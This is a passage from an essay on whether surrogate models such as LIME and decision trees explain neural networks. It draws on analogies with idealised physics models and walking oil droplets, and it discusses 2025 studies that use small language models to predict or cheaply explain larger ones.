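This summary is short, but a list of all 4,177 answers would agree with the observations just as well. The boxes are better because people can read them. Müller and colleagues class readability as a pragmatic virtue, which concerns a theory's usefulness and not its truth. They expect people to apply the surrogate to new cases, but they promise only to revise it when it fails. The answer about the nearest box is therefore only a suggestion until someone runs the network on the changed measurements.

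The boxes also cannot replace the network, because the rules organise answers that the network has already given. To find the right box for a new animal, someone first has to run LIME, which queries the network on 5,000 altered copies of the animal's measurements.

Van Fraassen's caution was about things that nobody can observe, but anyone who has a network's weights can record its activations. Müller and colleagues accept that surrogates with different internal logic can match the same outputs, and they include LIME's scores in the record to narrow the choice. They could also include activations, which the surrogate would then have to match. An auditor who can only query the network online has to remain neutral about its mechanism, but could investigate further with access to the weights.

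### Idealisations and Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She objects to surrogates because a readable one that matched the network on every input could replace it, while one that doesn't must be wrong about the network on some inputs, and the person reading it may not know which.

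Sullivan (2024) replies in *SIDEs* that scientists rely on false models all the time. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. It gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres for one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives 0.981. The simpler law shows that the interactions hardly matter here, because it leaves them out and still gives nearly the same pressure. In a half-litre container the two results are 49.2 and 39.5 atmospheres, so the interactions matter a great deal and the simpler law is unreliable.

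Other simplifications mislead, as in a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that Sullivan describes. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the simplification. Both models contain falsehoods, so a critic of surrogates has to show more than that surrogates contain falsehoods.

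According to Sullivan, the philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that LIME is a useful idealisation, like the gas law. He says a useful idealisation makes the model simpler, shows which factors make no difference, and focuses on a particular causal pattern. LIME's linear models are simple, they give unimportant features no weight, and they pick out the features behind one decision. Sullivan objects that this describes what LIME aims to do and leaves open whether it succeeds.

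Her own criterion, which she takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, is that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She turns this into two tests. Let b be the black box, e the surrogate, and X the features of a particular case. Then

map: e(x) = b(x) for every input x

elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant.

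The first test compares outputs. The second removes features from the black box's input and checks that its decision stays the same. Sullivan concludes that LIME fails the first test because it does not agree perfectly with the black box. She concludes the same about SHAP, a related method that divides the credit for an output among the features. She knows of no experiment that carries out the second test directly, but researchers have built models for which both methods hid the most important feature. This suggests that the methods do not reliably pass the second test.

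Elimination catches some errors that a comparison of outputs misses. Lakkaraju and Bastani's surrogate matched a model's output for every real person without showing that the model used a prohibited feature. Removing that feature from the model's input would change the model's decisions, so the surrogate would no longer match them. Most networks need a value for every input, so an auditor has to replace the removed feature with an average or another person's value, and the result may depend on which.

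A surrogate can pass elimination without being the only possible explanation. Suppose a network approves anyone with a high income or high savings, and an applicant has both. In one surrogate the approval depends only on income, and in another it depends only on savings. Both pass, because the network still approves the applicant if either feature is removed on its own.

Passing both tests also does not establish a shared mechanism. The pairs and crossed algorithms compare four bits in different orders, yet they give the same answer on all 16 inputs, and both use all four bits. Sullivan's tests therefore support claims about which inputs a decision depends on, but not about how the network combines them. Identifying those inputs still explains the decision, and is often the explanation an applicant wants.

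In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez doubts that surrogates are idealisations. Physicists introduce some idealisations to make a calculation manageable and hope to remove them later, but removing them all from a surrogate would turn it back into the network that nobody could understand. Other idealisations keep only the true causes of an event. But a fitting procedure can return many equally accurate surrogates that use different features, and Páez argues that they cannot all give the correct list of causes.

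He proposes judging a surrogate by whether it helps particular people use and manipulate the network successfully. If the loan auditor's tree implies that an applicant would get the loan with an income above $40,000, someone can enter an income above that amount and see whether the network approves the loan.

This criterion is only as good as the measure of success. Páez cites a study in which people answered questions about patients at risk of diabetes more accurately with a decision tree than with a list of rules. The tree was a surrogate for a random forest. People can read such a tree correctly and still be wrong about the forest wherever the two disagree, so a study also has to check their conclusions against the forest. Many researchers do not test people at all. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision.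 Only 36 of the papers included a user study.

These replies answer Rudin's objection in its general form, because an error is harmless if it does not affect the question at hand. But physicists know roughly where the gas law fails, whereas a loan applicant is unlikely to know where a surrogate fails. Sullivan therefore wants readers to be told clearly that such explanations are idealised.

Rudin's practical advice also holds where a simple model is accurate enough to use directly. Páez describes a rule for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, based only on their age and whether they had missed earlier court dates. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, it did about as well as random forests with 64 features. Páez presents it as an example of a toy surrogate, but by his description its developers fitted it to court data, not to another model's outputs. A court that used the rule could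 give it as the actual reason for a decision. For tasks such as recognising images, nobody has a comparably simple rule.

### Showing how a behaviour could arise

A model can be informative even if nobody thinks its target works the same way. In 2005 Yves Couder, Emmanuel Fort and their team in Paris found that an oil droplet can "walk" across a vibrating bath of oil. Each bounce makes a wave, and the vibration keeps the wave going. If the droplet lands on the side of a wave, the slope pushes it sideways. Waves from many earlier bounces add up, so the droplet's next move depends on where it has been.

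Walking droplets show some behaviour that physicists associate with quantum particles, such as orbiting each other only at certain distances. The team also reported that droplets passing through slits form diffraction patterns, but other researchers have struggled or failed to reproduce this. The droplets resemble the particles in Louis de Broglie's 1920s account of quantum mechanics, in which a wave guides each particle.

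Evans and Thébault (2020), in *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?*, ask whether the droplets are evidence for de Broglie's account. They contrast the droplets with the fluid experiments on black holes, where physicists compare a measurable effect in the fluid with a predicted effect of the same kind in the black hole. The visible wave on the oil instead corresponds to a guiding wave that is part of de Broglie's picture of reality but that no one could measure. Evans and Thébault call this kind of comparison an analogue illustration.

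They use Bayes' theorem to argue that an illustration does not confirm what it illustrates:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

Let H be the claim that guiding waves exist, and E the fact that physicists have produced a matching wave in oil. Physicists set up the correspondence themselves, and could have done so whether or not guiding waves exist, because people can build good illustrations of false theories too. P(E|H) therefore equals P(E), so P(H|E) equals P(H), and the oil wave is not evidence that guiding waves exist.

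The droplets offer a how-possibly explanation, which describes a way that something could happen without claiming that it does happen that way. Evans and Thébault say that such an explanation can show that a phenomenon is possible, prompt research on a more accurate model, and help people grasp an idea quickly. They warn that the droplets can illustrate very little about entanglement, the quantum phenomenon that is hardest to reproduce with ordinary objects.

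The argument about confirmation applies to many surrogates. A decision tree that can grow until it matches every recorded output, for example, will do so whatever the network does inside, so the match is no evidence that the network works like a tree. A close match from a tree limited to 15 questions is more informative, because the fitting procedure could not guarantee it. It suggests that the network's outputs follow a fairly simple pattern on the tested inputs, though the network could produce that pattern in many ways.

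A how-possibly explanation can still correct a mistaken assumption about what a task requires. If a short list of words, including irrelevant ones such as "Posting", separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism as well as a program did, it would show that the task can be done that well without representing what the messages are about. This would be true whether or not the program used the same list.

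A surrogate model can also suggest what to test. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted a mistake from the way a sparse model judged nested lists, then found that ordinary models made it too.

### Small models as guides to large ones

Two studies from 2025 used small language models to answer questions about larger ones. Neither required the models to share a mechanism, and both checked the answers against the larger models.

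In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) asked whether a change in training data affects small and large models in the same way. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different collections of text, then measured each model's loss (how badly it predicts text) on six test sets. If a small model does better after training on one collection than on another, a large model should too.

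The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with those of the largest models, which took 175 times more computation to train. Some small models could be useful guides even on two multiple-choice tests where they were no more accurate than random guessing, because their losses still tracked the large model's closely.

The smallest models, which took 370 times less computation than the largest, predicted the largest model's behavior poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two tests of question answering, but well on the other four tests. Predictions about individual questions were also less reliable for SQuAD than for HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. It is uncertain how far the result extends, because each correlation across training collections was calculated from only ten collections and the largest model was small by current standards.

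Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data worked much better than a random selection, and the benefit began to shrink only when the small model took a quarter of the computation to train that the large one did. In a separate test on image classifiers, they estimated how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the largest were almost as good as the largest network's own, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.21. A perfect score is 1, so even the largest network's estimates were only a rough guide to its behaviour.

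These experiments answer a causal question, since the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect on both small and large models. Researchers can learn that one collection of text would make a large model better at a task without learning what the model does differently inside. They can use the small models to predict which collection is better, but not necessarily how well the large model will perform.

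*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) investigates which parts of a prompt affect the answers of OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. One LIME explanation can take 1,000 altered prompts, so explaining 50 answers would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. The researchers instead generated the explanations from small, cheap models.

They included two checks because a small model may respond differently from GPT-4o. Before using a small model for a task, they compared its explanations with GPT-4o's on up to 50 examples, and accepted it if they could be 99% confident that its explanations had at least 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's. They then used its explanation for a prompt only if both models gave the same answer, and otherwise paid for one from GPT-4o.

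On average across 12 models, 98.9% of the approvals in the first check were correct. The savings depended on the task. For GPT-4o and LIME, the average cost fell by about 89% for film-review sentiment and about 71% for multiple-choice questions.

Liu and colleagues then used the explanations to edit prompts that contained worked examples. In one test, they removed as many examples as they could while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's performance. In another, they added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed the ones the explanations marked as harmful.

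| | Explanations from GPT-4o | Explanations from a small model | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| examples removed, school mathematics | 37.2% | 35.5% | 25.3% |
| examples removed, chemistry | 49.2% | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| accuracy after removing misleading examples, sentiment | 94.2% | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| accuracy after removing misleading examples, physical common sense | 91.5% | 90.7% | 79.6% |

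These results are better evidence of usefulness than the fidelity scores. Liu and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of altered prompts on which the explanation predicts the right answer. That share can be high simply because most alterations leave the answer unchanged. This may partly explain why their results look better than those of Chlenski and colleagues, who found only moderate agreement between models on how strongly deleting a sentence changes the preference for an answer. Liu and colleagues also screen out cases where the models disagree, and they expect small models to be less reliable guides on tasks that need complex reasoning.

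The explanations show which parts of the prompt the answer depends on, but not how GPT-4o uses those parts. This limitation doesn't matter to someone who wants to shorten a prompt, because they can run GPT-4o on the shorter version and see whether it still works.

### Which questions need the mechanism

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by how much it improves a decision. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that explanations helped people spot fake hotel reviews, but gave them little they did not already have when they judged whether a text was positive or negative. The same approach can be used to decide when a surrogate needs to share the network's mechanism.

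A surrogate doesn't need to share a network's mechanism to predict its outputs when new cases resemble the tested ones. For example, a developer choosing training data for a large model can rely on a small model that has predicted the large model's results well on the same kind of test. The developer should check the small model again if the test or the difference in size between the two models changes.

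An audit often does not require a surrogate that shares the network's mechanism. An auditor can find out whether a bank approves men more often than women by comparing the network's approval rates for each group, without using a surrogate. They can test whether the network uses race by changing race in the input and holding the other features fixed. A surrogate can suggest which features to test. But if the bank must give a rejected applicant the actual reason, reading one from a surrogate decision tree is not enough. Someone has to check that the network's decision depended on that feature, although they don't have to know which neurons were involved.

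A surrogate can help with some kinds of debugging. If it reveals that a classifier relies on an irrelevant word, a developer can remove the word from the training data, retrain the classifier and test it again. A surrogate is less helpful for repairing the network's internals directly, because a model fitted to outputs contains no information about backup components.

Knowing the mechanism matters most when we need assurance about unseen cases, particularly when a single rare failure would be serious. The counter that sticks at 999 behaves exactly like the parity machine on every string of up to 999 inputs, so a surrogate fitted to those strings would not reveal that the counter can fail on longer ones. An investigator who could see how the counter moves between all its states would notice that it never leaves state 999, and could predict the failure without running a test. Seeing only the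 first 900 states would not be enough.
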